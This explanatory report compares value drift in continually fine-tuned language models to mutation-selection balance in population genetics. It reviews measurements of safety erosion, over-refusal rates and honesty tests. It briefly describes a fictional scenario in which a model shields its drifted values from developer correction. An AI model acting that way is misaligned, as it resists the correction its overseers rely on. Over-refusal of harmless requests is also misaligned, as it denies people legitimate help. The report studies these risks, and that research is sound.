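# Mutation-selection balance as a model of value drift under continual fine-tuning

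## Value drift and the vocabulary of population genetics

Mutation-selection balance is the equilibrium at which natural selection removes harmful variants from a population as fast as mutation creates them. J. B. S. Haldane first used the idea in 1935 to estimate a human mutation rate from the frequency of haemophilia. Later theorists studied how much inherited information a population can maintain despite a steady supply of copying errors. Language models have a similar problem. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly, then train it further on other things, and it loses some of the earlier behaviour. If feedback corresponds to selection, and the disturbance from each new round of training corresponds to mutation, the genetic theory might give a limit on how much of the intended behaviour a model can keep.

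### How later training disturbs earlier training

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts a very large body of text well. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it has no settled tendency to be helpful or to refuse a dangerous request.

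Alignment training supplies that tendency, usually in two stages. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes both. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to make those responses more likely. In preference optimisation, people compare pairs of responses, and training shifts probability from the rejected response to the chosen one.

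Few models stay unchanged. Developers add skills, and businesses adapt models to customer service, law or medicine. Continual fine-tuning means training an already trained model on a series of new datasets, with each run starting from the result of the last and changing the same weights. At each step, the training procedure calculates which small change to the weights would reduce the error on the current data, and makes it. The calculation ignores the error on older data, so nothing stops that error from rising. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result, catastrophic forgetting, as the physical overwriting of the parameters that held the earlier task.

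*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) explains why fine-tuning on maths problems breaks safety guardrails, even though unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The directions that affect safety change as training moves through the space of weights, so a run that starts out harmless can bend towards them. Under the paper's assumptions, the damage early in a run grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so a run twice as long could do sixteen times the harm.

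"Overwriting" is probably too strong a word for what fine-tuning does to a model's values. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model whose safe behaviour has weakened relearns it substantially faster than it first learned it. Some trace of the alignment training must therefore survive in the weights after the behaviour has faded from the model's answers. This makes it harder to count what an update destroys, because behavioural tests measure only the answers.

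### What value drift is, and how to measure it

Value drift occurs when, over successive updates, the behaviour that reflects a model's values moves away from what its developers intended. Bhatia and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any shift in expressed values during training, wanted or unwanted. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points in training, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, and the shift was essentially complete after 9% of the run. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, prefers "disposition drift", meaning change in stable tendencies such as accepting correction or passing up a chance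 to gain influence.

Work on repeated fine-tuning mostly measures refusal, which is a narrower property than values. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. In Kaplan's tests of open models, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice raised this rate from 13% to 38%. A low rate is not enough by itself, because a model that refuses everything scores zero. Testers therefore also measure over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Reducing one can increase the other. Anthropic reports that on cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also over-refuses more often.

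Honesty tests check whether a model invents facts, goes along with a false premise, or misstates things under pressure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores of 80.0% on false premises and 95.4% on honesty under pressure, a difference that a single "honesty" figure would hide. Sycophancy tests count how often a model flatters its user or gives in when the user is wrong.

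All these rates are noisy because a model's answers to the same question vary. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Kaplan's own test used 35 harmful requests and could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points. Small reported changes in attack success rate may therefore be noise.

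A deeper difficulty is that loss of refusals is only a proxy for a change of values. Kaplan fine-tuned two models on correct, harmless medical advice. Refusals of harmful requests then fell by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points in Qwen3.5-9B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Yet neither model became detectably more self-interested on separate questions that offered it more resources or autonomy than its task needed. Kaplan labels the drop in refusals exploratory, and the self-interest test could easily have missed a change of several points in Llama. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if refusing is partly a habit that can weaken while other dispositions stay the same.

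A test of visible behaviour can report a loss of values when they have hardly changed, and it can also miss a real one. After training on advice that was three-quarters harmful, Qwen looked unchanged on the self-interest questions as long as it reasoned before answering. When it answered without reasoning, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 points less often than the version trained on correct advice.

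### The genetic terms

Suppose a population has 100 organisms, such as bacteria, that are haploid, meaning each carries a single copy of its genetic material. One site in that material, called a locus, has two variants, or alleles, A and a. An organism's genotype is the set of alleles it carries, which with one locus is either A or a. In this population, 80 organisms carry A and 20 carry a. Fitness is the average number of offspring an organism leaves. If fitness is 1 for A and 0.9 for a, the population's average fitness is 0.98.

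Selection is the change that follows from differences in fitness. The 20 carriers of *a* leave 18 offspring on average and the 80 carriers of *A* leave 80, so the share of *a* falls from 20% to 18.4%. Mutation is a change in an allele during copying. Suppose that one in a hundred offspring of *A* parents carries *a*, a rate far above real ones but large enough to make the effect visible. The share of *a* then rises to 19.2%.

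*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reviews the standard equation for this process, in which selection and mutation each contribute a term to the change in average fitness. In the example, selection adds about 0.0016 and mutation subtracts about 0.0008. As *a* becomes rarer, selection removes fewer carriers while mutation keeps producing them, so the decline of *a* stops at a frequency above zero, called the mutation-selection balance.

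Chance also affects how common a variant is. If the next generation has room for only 100 organisms, which offspring fill the places is partly random, and the number carrying *a* will vary around 19.2 with a standard deviation of about 4. The expected fall from 20 to 19.2 is too small to detect against that variation. This random change in the frequency of variants in a finite population is called genetic drift. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares it to the way rare surnames vanish from small villages with nothing selecting against them. Drift is weaker in larger populations. In a population of a million with the same proportions, the expected fall is about 8,200 organisms and the standard deviation about 400, so the effect of selection is easy to detect.

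Genetic drift and value drift have little in common besides the word "drift". Genetic drift has no preferred direction and results only from random sampling in a finite population. Value drift is any observed change in a model's behaviour, whatever the cause, including training data that consistently push it in one direction.

### Bits, divergence and the question of a ceiling

Comparing the information that feedback supplies with the information that updates destroy requires a common unit, such as the bit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Picking one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a locus was equally likely to hold A or a before selection settled it on A, it now holds one bit.

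Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures in the same unit how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all outcomes x. Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request 90% of the time, and after an update only 60% of the time. The divergence of the new behaviour from the old is

0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.1) = −0.35 + 0.80 = 0.45 bits.

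In natural logarithms, the same quantity is 0.31 nats. The order of comparison matters, because the divergence of the old behaviour from the new is only 0.33 bits. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The divergence over complete answers, rather than just the two categories "refuse" and "comply", is at least as large because it also counts changes in wording.

That last property makes KL divergence a measure of change in general. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses its expected value to define how far a model's written reasoning has strayed from human language, which is a matter of style and legibility. A model could keep its values despite a large divergence, or lose an important refusal with only a small one.

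*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) puts the information supplied by one human comparison at about 1 to 2 bits. Ten thousand comparisons would then carry at most some 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, and less if many of them are redundant. Each later update destroys part of what earlier feedback installed. If the loss grows with the amount already held, as it would if every update destroyed a fixed fraction, then at some point loss must equal gain, and more feedback of the same kind could not carry the model past that point. The central question is whether alignment-relevant behaviour has such a ceiling, and whether it is low enough to matter.

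*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) gives part of an answer for the case without repeated updates. It treats human judgement as a channel of limited capacity and derives a lower bound on error. If people might want any of 1,024 equally likely things, identifying the right one takes 10 bits. If feedback conveys at most 4 bits about which it is, then in the simplest case, where an action is either right or wrong, the error rate is at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10, or one half. More labels do not lower this bound while the capacity stays fixed. The model is static, however, so it leaves out the loss of what the learner has already acquired, which is the half of the problem that mutation represents.

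No published work appears to state the genetic bound for safe behaviour directly. The model combines separate literatures on population genetics, information theory and fine-tuning experiments, and is not an established theory. The nearest framework is Gilestro's, which matches concepts in machine learning to concepts in population genetics. An item of knowledge corresponds to an allele, training on a finite sample of another model's output to genetic drift, and fresh real data to immigration. The framework covers capabilities, particularly model collapse (the degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models), but not safety. Its account of irreversible loss also omits the mutational mechanism that drives such loss in biology.

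Other related papers study evolving populations of AI systems, whereas this report concerns one model trained repeatedly. Harris models AIs that design their own successors. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates beliefs whose spread depends on imperfect alignment tests, and likens mutation to a fine-tune that changes a model slightly. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built small models that reproduce by training their offspring, and found that traits under selection adapt while the rest drift.

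The closest idea in AI safety writing is called the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal describe it through a fictional scenario in which a model's values shift, its developers train them back, and the corrections work for a while. The model also starts looking for ways to protect its new values from the developers, which has no counterpart in the simple haploid theory.

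## How mutation and selection balance, and what the balance costs

The haploid theory starts with a single site in the genome that has a working variant, *A*, and a harmful one, *a*. Carriers of *a* leave 1 − s offspring for every one that carriers of *A* leave, so s measures how strongly selection acts. Each time *A* is copied, it mutates to *a* with probability μ. Mutations from *a* back to *A* are usually much rarer, and the basic theory leaves them out.

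### The equilibrium and the load

Let q be the frequency of *a*. Average fitness is then (1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − s), which simplifies to 1 − sq. Selection changes the share of *A* from 1 − q to (1 − q)/(1 − sq), where dividing by the average keeps the shares adding up to one. Mutation then converts a fraction μ of the *A* copies, so the next generation starts with an *A* share of

(1 − q)(1 − μ)/(1 − sq).

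At equilibrium this equals the 1 − q that the previous generation started with. Cancelling 1 − q leaves 1 − μ = 1 − sq, and therefore

q = μ/s.

With the values from the earlier example of 100 organisms (s = 0.1 and μ = 0.01), the share of *a* falls from 20% and settles at 10%. This result holds only while μ is smaller than s. If μ is larger, *a* takes over completely.

The genetic load is the amount by which a population's average fitness falls below that of its best genotype. At this site the load is sq, and since q = μ/s, it equals μ regardless of the strength of selection. Haldane published this result in 1937, in a paper that the geneticist James Crow, in a foreword to *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990), counts among Haldane's two most famous.

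At equilibrium, mild mutations reduce a population's average fitness as much as severe ones. Suppose μ = 0.001. If *a* halves its carriers' fitness, two organisms in a thousand carry it, and each one's fitness is lower by 0.5. If *a* reduces fitness by only 1%, a hundred in a thousand carry it, and each one's fitness is lower by 0.01. The total loss is the same in both cases, one organism's worth of fitness per thousand. A mild mutation does less harm in each generation but persists for more generations, about 1/s of them on average. Milder selection therefore spreads the same loss over more organisms, and only a lower mutation rate reduces it.

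A genome has many such sites. Suppose there are L of them and their effects on fitness multiply. Average fitness is then (1 − μ) multiplied by itself L times, which is very close to exp(−U), where U = Lμ is the number of new harmful mutations per genome in each generation. The load is

1 − exp(−U).

For U = 0.1 it is about 10%, for U = 1 it is 63%, and for U = 5 it is 99.3%.

*Extension of the Haldane-Muller principle of mutation load with application for estimating* covers asexual populations that are still evolving. If m is a population's average growth rate, U is its mutation rate, and v is the rate at which new mutations spread through the whole population, then dm/dU = v/U − 1, provided that each genotype's growth rate does not depend on U. When no new mutation spreads that far, v is zero and raising U lowers m by the same amount, as Haldane found. When every mutation is harmless, v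 equals U and raising U does not lower m. How much a given amount of change lowers growth therefore depends on how much of it is harmful, which is hard to measure even in bacteria.

### The error threshold

The load formula measures average fitness against that of the best genotype and assumes that this genotype is still present. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out when the best genotype disappears.

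Eigen considered self-copying molecules of length L. The best sequence, called the master sequence, makes σ copies for every copy that any other sequence makes. Each site copies correctly with probability 1 − μ, so the whole sequence copies correctly with probability of about exp(−μL). For each copy that a competitor makes, the master sequence produces σ exp(−μL) perfect copies of itself. If that number is above 1, the master sequence can hold its place. If it is below 1, the master's share shrinks every generation until nothing is left of it, even though no other sequence copies itself faster. Taking logarithms gives the condition for survival:

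L < ln(σ)/μ.

With σ = 10 and μ = 0.001, the limit is about 2,300 sites. At 1,000 sites the master sequence makes up about 30% of the population at equilibrium, and at 2,000 sites about 4%. Stronger selection helps only a little, because the limit depends on the logarithm of σ. Raising σ from 10 to 100 doubles the limit, and so does halving the error rate.

The threshold is sharp because of an extreme assumption about fitness, that one error does as much damage as a hundred. If each additional error instead multiplies fitness by 1 − s, the best sequence becomes rarer as U grows but never disappears from an infinite population. Under the first assumption, safe behaviour would collapse without warning once updates became too destructive, whereas under the second it would decline gradually and a developer would see warning signs.

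### Muller's ratchet and mutational meltdown

Real populations are finite, and this causes trouble even where there is no error threshold. Suppose again that each mutation multiplies fitness by 1 − s. Every generation adds U harmful mutations to the average genome, and selection removes a fraction s of those already there. The two balance when the average genome carries U/s mutations. The number varies between organisms according to a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare independent events, so the share with no harmful mutations at all is exp(−U/s). In a population of N organisms, the fittest class therefore has about

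N exp(−U/s)

members. With N = 10,000, U = 0.5 and s = 0.05, the average genome carries ten harmful mutations and the expected size of the fittest class is 0.45, less than one organism. Sooner or later, chance will leave this class with no offspring.

In an asexual population without back mutation, the loss of the best class is permanent. Organisms with one mutation are now the best available, and they produce offspring with two. Hermann Muller compared the process to a ratchet in 1964 because the population cannot reverse these losses. Sexual reproduction can reverse them, since two parents with different mutations can have a child with neither. In a genome of finite length, back mutations also eventually stop the decline, because there are more chances to repair a site as more sites break, but fitness may be far below its starting point by then.

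The strength of selection, s, affects the size of the fittest class, although it had no effect on Haldane's load. Doubling s to 0.1 in the same population raises the expected size of that class from 0.45 to 67. Mild mutations are therefore more dangerous than severe ones in a small population, because selection removes them slowly and they accumulate in every lineage.

Some mutations are so mild that selection hardly affects them. How strongly selection affects a mutation depends on Ns, the population size multiplied by the selective disadvantage. In a standard haploid model, a harmful mutation spreads to the whole population 2Ns/(exp(2Ns) − 1) times as often as a neutral one. For Ns = 5 this ratio is about 0.0005, and selection stops nearly every such mutation. For Ns = 1 it is 0.31. For Ns = 0.1 it is 0.90, so the mutation spreads almost as if it did no harm. Selection in a population of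 1,000 therefore cannot protect a site where an error reduces fitness by one part in 10,000, because random sampling outweighs it. Each such site still matters to the organism, and thousands of them together can matter a great deal.

In 1990, Michael Lynch and Wilfried Gabriel allowed the population size, N, to change. We have held N constant so far, which assumes that even a damaged population can fill all its places. Suppose that an organism free of mutations leaves three surviving offspring and that each mutation carried by the whole population reduces this number by 2%. After 55 such mutations the number falls below one, and the population starts to shrink. A smaller N lowers Ns at every site, so more mutations escape selection, fitness falls further and the population shrinks faster. Lynch and Gabriel called this mutational meltdown. It can happen only if harmful mutations reduce the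 absolute number of survivors, not just an organism's rank among its competitors.

### Tests in organisms

In a mutation-accumulation experiment, biologists remove almost all selection to observe the effects of mutation. They start many lines from one ancestor and continue each line, every generation or every few generations, from one or two individuals chosen without regard to fitness. N is then so small that all but the most harmful mutations can persist. Each generation, average fitness should fall by about Us and the variance between lines should grow by about Us². Dividing the square of the first rate by the second gives an estimate of U, which is a minimum if the mutations differ in severity.

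Terumi Mukai published the first adequate data for fruit flies in 1964. According to *Rates and effects of deleterious mutations and their evolutionary consequences*, Mukai estimated around 0.3 harmful mutations per gamete (sperm or egg) in each generation. Later estimates for flies vary widely. In 1996 Travis Kibota and Michael Lynch put 50 lines of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* through 300 single-cell bottlenecks, or roughly 7,500 generations. They estimated that the harmful mutation rate, U, was at least 0.0002 and that each mutation reduced fitness by at most 1.2% on average. Fitness declines when selection stops, as the theory requires, but the two values of U differ more than a thousandfold, so a single "typical" mutation rate would be useless for predicting the load of a particular organism.

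Clifford Zeyl, Melissa Mizesko and Arjan de Visser looked for meltdown in yeast in 2001. They kept 12 populations with a normal mutation rate and 12 with a rate about a hundred times higher. Each day they transferred a fixed fraction of each culture, so that slower growth would mean fewer cells. Effective population sizes were near 250. Two populations, both with the high mutation rate, died out within about 2,900 generations. One had suffered a large drop in fitness shortly before. When the experimenters restarted it from cells frozen after the drop, it died out again, but populations restarted from cells frozen before the drop survived. This is good evidence for meltdown in that population. But the other ten high-mutation populations lasted to the end, which suggests that meltdown was slow or uncommon even under conditions designed to produce it.

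Drugs that cause mutations can raise U directly. RNA viruses already copy themselves inaccurately, so a modest increase might be enough to destroy them. In 2001, Shane Crotty, Craig Cameron and Raul Andino treated poliovirus with the antiviral drug ribavirin. A dose that increased mutation 9.7-fold reduced the infectivity of the viral genomes by 99.3% after one round of infection. If every harmful mutation were fatal, that loss would correspond to about five harmful mutations per genome, since 1 − exp(−5) is 99.3%.

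Crotty and colleagues interpreted the result as a demonstration of Eigen's threshold, but it equally fits the simpler explanation that genomes with enough errors do not work, whether or not the best sequence has lost a competition with its mutants. Results from one round of infection cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In a longer experiment, Rachael Springman and colleagues (2010) grew a large population of the DNA virus T7, which infects bacteria, with a mutagen that caused about four non-lethal mutations per genome in each generation. They expected fitness to fall substantially, as the theory predicts, but after 200 generations it had risen. There was still a load, since the average genome carried 245 mutations and each infected cell released 80% fewer viruses on average, but beneficial mutations more than made up for it. The simple load formula leaves out the fact that a high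 mutation rate also produces more beneficial mutations.

### Neglect and trade-off in Lenski's bacteria

All these experiments concern overall fitness. A developer who fine-tunes a model for a new task worries more narrowly that the model will lose abilities or habits the new task does not exercise. The closest biological test comes from Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment. Since 1988, 12 populations of *E. coli* have lived in flasks where glucose is the only food the ancestor could use. Every day the experimenters move 1% of each culture to fresh medium, where it goes through about 6.6 generations. The populations vary between roughly 5 million and 500 million cells, so genetic drift is weak. The ancestor could also grow on many substances that the flasks lack, so the experiment tests what happens to abilities that no longer help the bacteria grow.

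Abilities that go unused during growth on glucose can disappear in two ways. In decay by neglect, or mutation accumulation, mutations damage an unused gene and selection does not remove them because the damage doesn't affect growth on glucose. In loss by trade-off, or antagonistic pleiotropy, a mutation that damages the unused ability also improves growth on glucose, so selection spreads it. Losses by neglect should be slow and random, and should happen faster in populations with high mutation rates. Trade-offs should produce the same losses in many populations, mostly early on, when adaptation to glucose is fastest.

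Vaughn Cooper and Lenski used these differences to separate the two in 2000. Cooper's doctoral thesis, *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (2000), includes this work as a chapter and reports tests of three clones from each population at 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 generations. The tests used plates containing many possible foods and a dye whose colour reflects respiration. By generation 2,000, respiration had declined in parallel across the populations on nine of the 64 foods with reliable readings. The number rose to 16 by generation 10,000 and then stayed there.

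Three populations had acquired faults in DNA repair that made their mutation rates about 100 times higher. If neglect were the main cause, these mutators should have lost far more than the others. They had lost slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.199). Cooper, Bennett and Lenski (2001), in *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations*, similarly found that growth at extreme temperatures did not decline more in mutators than in populations with normal mutation rates.

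The mechanism is clear for one ability, growth on the sugar ribose, which all 12 populations lost within 2,000 generations. Deletions in the ribose genes caused the loss. They arose unusually often, about once in 20,000 cell divisions, and selection favoured them directly because they made cells 1 to 2% fitter on glucose.

Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx reopened the question with a different measurement in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (2014). They also repeated the dye test, which showed a decline even on glucose, where the bacteria had become about 70% fitter by generation 20,000. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the dye registered respiration although the bacteria did not grow. The dye test is a poor guide to changes in other abilities because it reported a loss in the ability that was under selection.

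Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth rates. At generation 20,000, growth on the tested foods had improved in 165 cases and worsened in 99. By generation 50,000, declines outnumbered improvements, 167 to 119. The mutators accounted for most of this reversal. Five of the seven mutator strains had become worse on nearly every alternative food, while the strains with normal mutation rates still had more improvements (80) than declines (52).

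A further experiment suggested how the decay happens. Many random mutations make proteins less stable, and lower temperatures should partly compensate. Leiby and Marx grew the generation-50,000 strains at 30°C instead of their usual 37°C. Relative to the ancestor, mutators did better at the lower temperature in 98 cases and worse in 37, while strains with normal mutation rates did better in 56 and worse in 57. Among the mutators, 35 of 61 completely lost abilities came back at 30°C. Much of the machinery for them was evidently still there but no longer worked at 37°C.

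These results led Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, to accept that mutation accumulation turned the mutators into glucose specialists over the long run. Cooper still attributes the early parallel losses mainly to trade-offs. The mutation rates support this division. The ancestor's rate is about 0.001 mutations per genome per generation, so a lineage would pick up only about two neutral mutations in 2,000 generations, too few to explain nine parallel losses. A mutator with a rate of 0.06 would pick up around 1,800 over the 30,000 generations between the two samples that Leiby and Marx tested.

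Change also doesn't automatically cause trade-offs. Sane, Miranda and Agashe (2018), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations*, examined 80 single mutations in *E. coli* that had arisen under weak selection. About 46% affected growth on more than one food, but only 11% helped growth on one food and hurt it on another. The proportion probably varies with the environment. *The problem of mediocre generalists* describes an experiment by Susanna Remold and colleagues in which the relative importance of neglect and trade-offs seemed to depend on the environment.

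A function that is merely neglected needs less protection than one whose loss is an advantage. A neglected function survives in most of a large population if losing it lowers fitness by much more than both μ and 1/N per generation. Both numbers are tiny in Lenski's flasks, so occasionally feeding the bacteria a neglected food could be enough to preserve their ability to use it. Where losing the function brings a 1 to 2% advantage, as it did with ribose, selection will keep it only if using it brings a larger benefit. If fine-tuning resembles the first case, a little safety feedback would do much to preserve refusals. If refusals interfere with the new task, the feedback would have to outweigh whatever the model gains by dropping them.

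### The dispute over the human genome

The best-known attempt to use load to set an upper limit on inherited information concerns humans. Muller warned in 1950 that harmful mutations might place an unbearable burden on the human population. Later biologists reversed the argument, reasoning that because humanity has survived, the number of sites where a mutation can do harm must be limited, and the rest of the genome must be "junk" whose exact sequence does not matter.

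*The Case for Junk DNA* gives a simple version of the calculation. Each person is born with roughly 70 to 150 new mutations. If a population can sustain only about one harmful mutation per person per generation, at most about 1% of the genome can depend on its exact sequence. More recent models allow populations to sustain several slightly harmful mutations per person, and estimates of how many each person gets range from 2.1 to 10 per generation, which raises the limit to about 10%.

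In a 1995 article titled in part "why have we not died 100 times over?", Alexey Kondrashov pointed out a different danger, from sites where Ns is so low that errors accumulate almost freely. Suppose that 10% of a billion sites are of this kind and that an error at each reduces fitness by one part in a million on average. The combined harm is then on the order of 100 times what it takes to kill one person. Since people are alive, at least one premise must be wrong. Kondrashov considered two explanations. Harmful mutations might do disproportionately more damage in combination, so that selection removes many of them at once, or selection might act on how a person compares with competitors instead of on absolute survival.

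The argument became prominent again after ENCODE, a large project to map biochemical activity in the human genome, assigned a function to 80% of it. In *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2017), the evolutionary biologist Dan Graur responded with a calculation based on fertility. If harmful mutations reduce the average person's chance of surviving and reproducing, parents must have more children to keep the population constant, and they can have only so many. In *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported*, Kever reports Graur's conclusion that the functional share is probably 10 to 15%, and at most 25%.

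Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, objected that Graur's calculation compares the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations. Humans are diploid, with two copies of each site, so the fitness of such a person relative to the average is exp(2nu), where n is the number of functional sites and u is the rate of harmful mutation per site. If 5% of the genome is functional and u is 5 × 10⁻⁹, this is 4.95. But if each mutation reduces fitness by 1% when both copies have it and 0.5% when only one does, an average person carries about 320 harmful mutations. The chance of having none is exp(−320), so no such person has ever lived or ever will.

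Galeota-Sprung and colleagues therefore asked how fit the best person in a real population would be. The number of harmful mutations follows a Poisson distribution with mean 4nu/s, or 320 in this example, and a standard deviation equal to the square root of the mean, about 18. They took the luckiest of a billion people to have five standard deviations fewer than average, which leaves about 230. Each missing mutation is worth s/2, so the best person's fitness relative to the average is

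exp(5√(nus)),

or 1.56 in the example. Five standard deviations is a little low for a sample of a billion, where six would be closer, but six would raise the result only to about 1.7. The two standards differ more and more as the functional share grows:

| Functional share of genome | Person with no harmful mutations | Fittest person likely to exist, s = 0.01 | Fittest person likely to exist, s = 0.001 |
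|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| 5% | 4.95 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 24.5 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| 25% | 3,000 | 2.72 | 1.37 |
| 50% | 8.9 million | 4.11 | 1.56 |
| 100% | 79 trillion | 7.39 | 1.88 |

*Fitness relative to a population average of 1, as calculated by Galeota-Sprung and colleagues.*

Graur put the highest tolerable average fertility at 1.8 children per adult. With the mutation rate that Galeota-Sprung and colleagues prefer, his approach would limit the functional share of the genome to between 2 and 10%, depending on how one interprets the fertility requirement. Their own approach sets no clear limit. If 80% of the genome is functional, as ENCODE claimed, their formula makes the fittest person about six times as fit as the average when s is 0.01, and less than twice as fit when s is 0.001. The strength of selection drops out of Haldane's result, but it matters when the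 average person is compared with people who could exist.

The naive limit was too strict because it treated fitness as absolute, measured against a perfect genome. Selection can work on the differences between living individuals, which are modest, so parents don't need to be able to outbreed an imaginary flawless competitor. This doesn't make ENCODE's figure right. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues take no position on the true share, but they note that comparisons between species suggest 3 to 15%.

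For many microbes, the old standard is realistic. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues put nu at about 0.0001 in *E. coli*. With s = 0.001, about 90% of cells would carry no harmful mutations, and the genotype without any would be the most common.

Their reply also assumes that the human population survives. They set average fitness to 1 because human numbers must have stayed roughly constant over long periods. This is reasonable for their purpose, but the calculation then cannot measure how much healthier people would be without their mutations. In the 5% example, the average person has only about a fifth of the fitness of one without these mutations. A species can survive with that shortfall as long as everyone shares it. But a safety test scores a model against a fixed standard, so the model's absolute shortfall still matters.

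## How many bits selection can gain and keep

Load measures the fitness a population loses to mutation, and the error threshold limits the length of sequence it can hold. Comparing either with the feedback given to a language model requires a limit in bits, and there are two. One is how fast selection can add information to a genome, and the other is how much it can keep there despite continuing mutation. A population could gain information quickly and still be unable to hold much, just as a developer could train refusals into a model in a week and lose them over the following year.

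### The early limits

Haldane proposed a limit on gain in 1957. Suppose that an advantageous allele starts at frequency p₀ and spreads until every organism carries it. While its frequency is p, average fitness falls short of the carriers' fitness by about s(1 − p). Haldane added up this shortfall over all the generations that the spread takes. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, an undated blog post on selection and information theory, gives a short derivation. The frequency rises by about sp(1 − p) per generation, so the allele spends dp/[sp(1 − p)] generations between p and p + dp. The total cost, with p running from p₀ to 1, is

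∫ s(1 − p)/[sp(1 − p)] dp = ∫ dp/p = −ln p₀.

The strength of selection cancels out of Haldane's cost, as it did in the load. For an allele that starts in one organism out of 1,024, the cost is 6.9 nats whether the allele takes a hundred generations to spread or ten thousand. That equals 10 bits, which is also the information needed to pick one possibility out of 1,024. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts that Motoo Kimura noticed this match in 1961 and equated Haldane's cost with the information gained by fixing the allele.

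If every bit requires selection in this way, the amount of selection a population can sustain limits how fast it gains information. Robert Worden published such a speed limit in 1995, and *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates it. The genetic information expressed in part of an organism cannot increase faster than a rate set by the selection pressure on that part. According to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong, the limit for a mammal species as a whole is roughly one bit per generation.

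The early limit on how much information selection can keep follows from Haldane's mutation load and Eigen's error threshold. If a population can tolerate about one new harmful mutation per genome per generation, it can keep about 1/μ functional sites, where μ is the mutation rate per site per generation.

### The 2007 argument and its failure

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) estimates how much meaningful information the human genome could contain. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection has kept one in eight, which is 3 bits of selection. Yudkowsky put the realistic figure for mammals at about 1 bit per generation. Every harmful mutation, however mild, must eventually cause one death, so every meaningful base takes the same amount of selection to maintain. With one copying error per 100 million bases, one bit of selection per generation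 would support 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, and the results contradicted it. Each pair of parents had four children, the fitter half of the population survived, and genes recombined freely. Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster and ran it with 1,000 organisms and 1,000 sites. The number of intact sites grew as 1/μ², not 1/μ. At μ = 0.005, about 947 sites stayed intact, compared with a 1/μ value of 200.

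The mistake, according to the LessWrong summary, was to assume that one death removes only one mutation. Selection falls mainly on organisms with more mutations than average. Suppose the average organism carries K harmful mutations, shuffled at random through the population. The number varies between organisms with a standard deviation of about √K, so removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about 0.8√K. A genome of n sites receives about nμ new mutations per generation. The two balance when

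K ≈ (nμ/0.8)².

If at most a tenth of the sites may be broken, n can be as large as 0.064/μ². For μ = 0.001 that allows 64,000 sites, compared with 1,000 under the old rule. The formula gets the dependence on μ right, but its predictions are rough. It predicts 39 broken sites for Wei Dai's run at μ = 0.005, which had 53. At the human mutation rate it allows far more sites than the genome has, so the 25-megabyte bound no longer applies.

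Recombination is essential to this result. Removing the worse half leaves survivors with similar numbers of mutations, so selection has little variation to act on. Recombination restores that variation by giving some children many mutations and others few. With random mating, the program kept 20 sites at a mutation rate of 0.1. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post changed the program to asexual reproduction and found that it kept about 6 sites at that rate, 12 or 13 at 0.05, and 27 at 0.025. These figures are close to Eigen's threshold, ln(σ)/μ, which gives 6.9, 13.9 and 27.7 for σ = 2. Here σ is 2 because removing half the population lets the best genotype at most double its share each generation.

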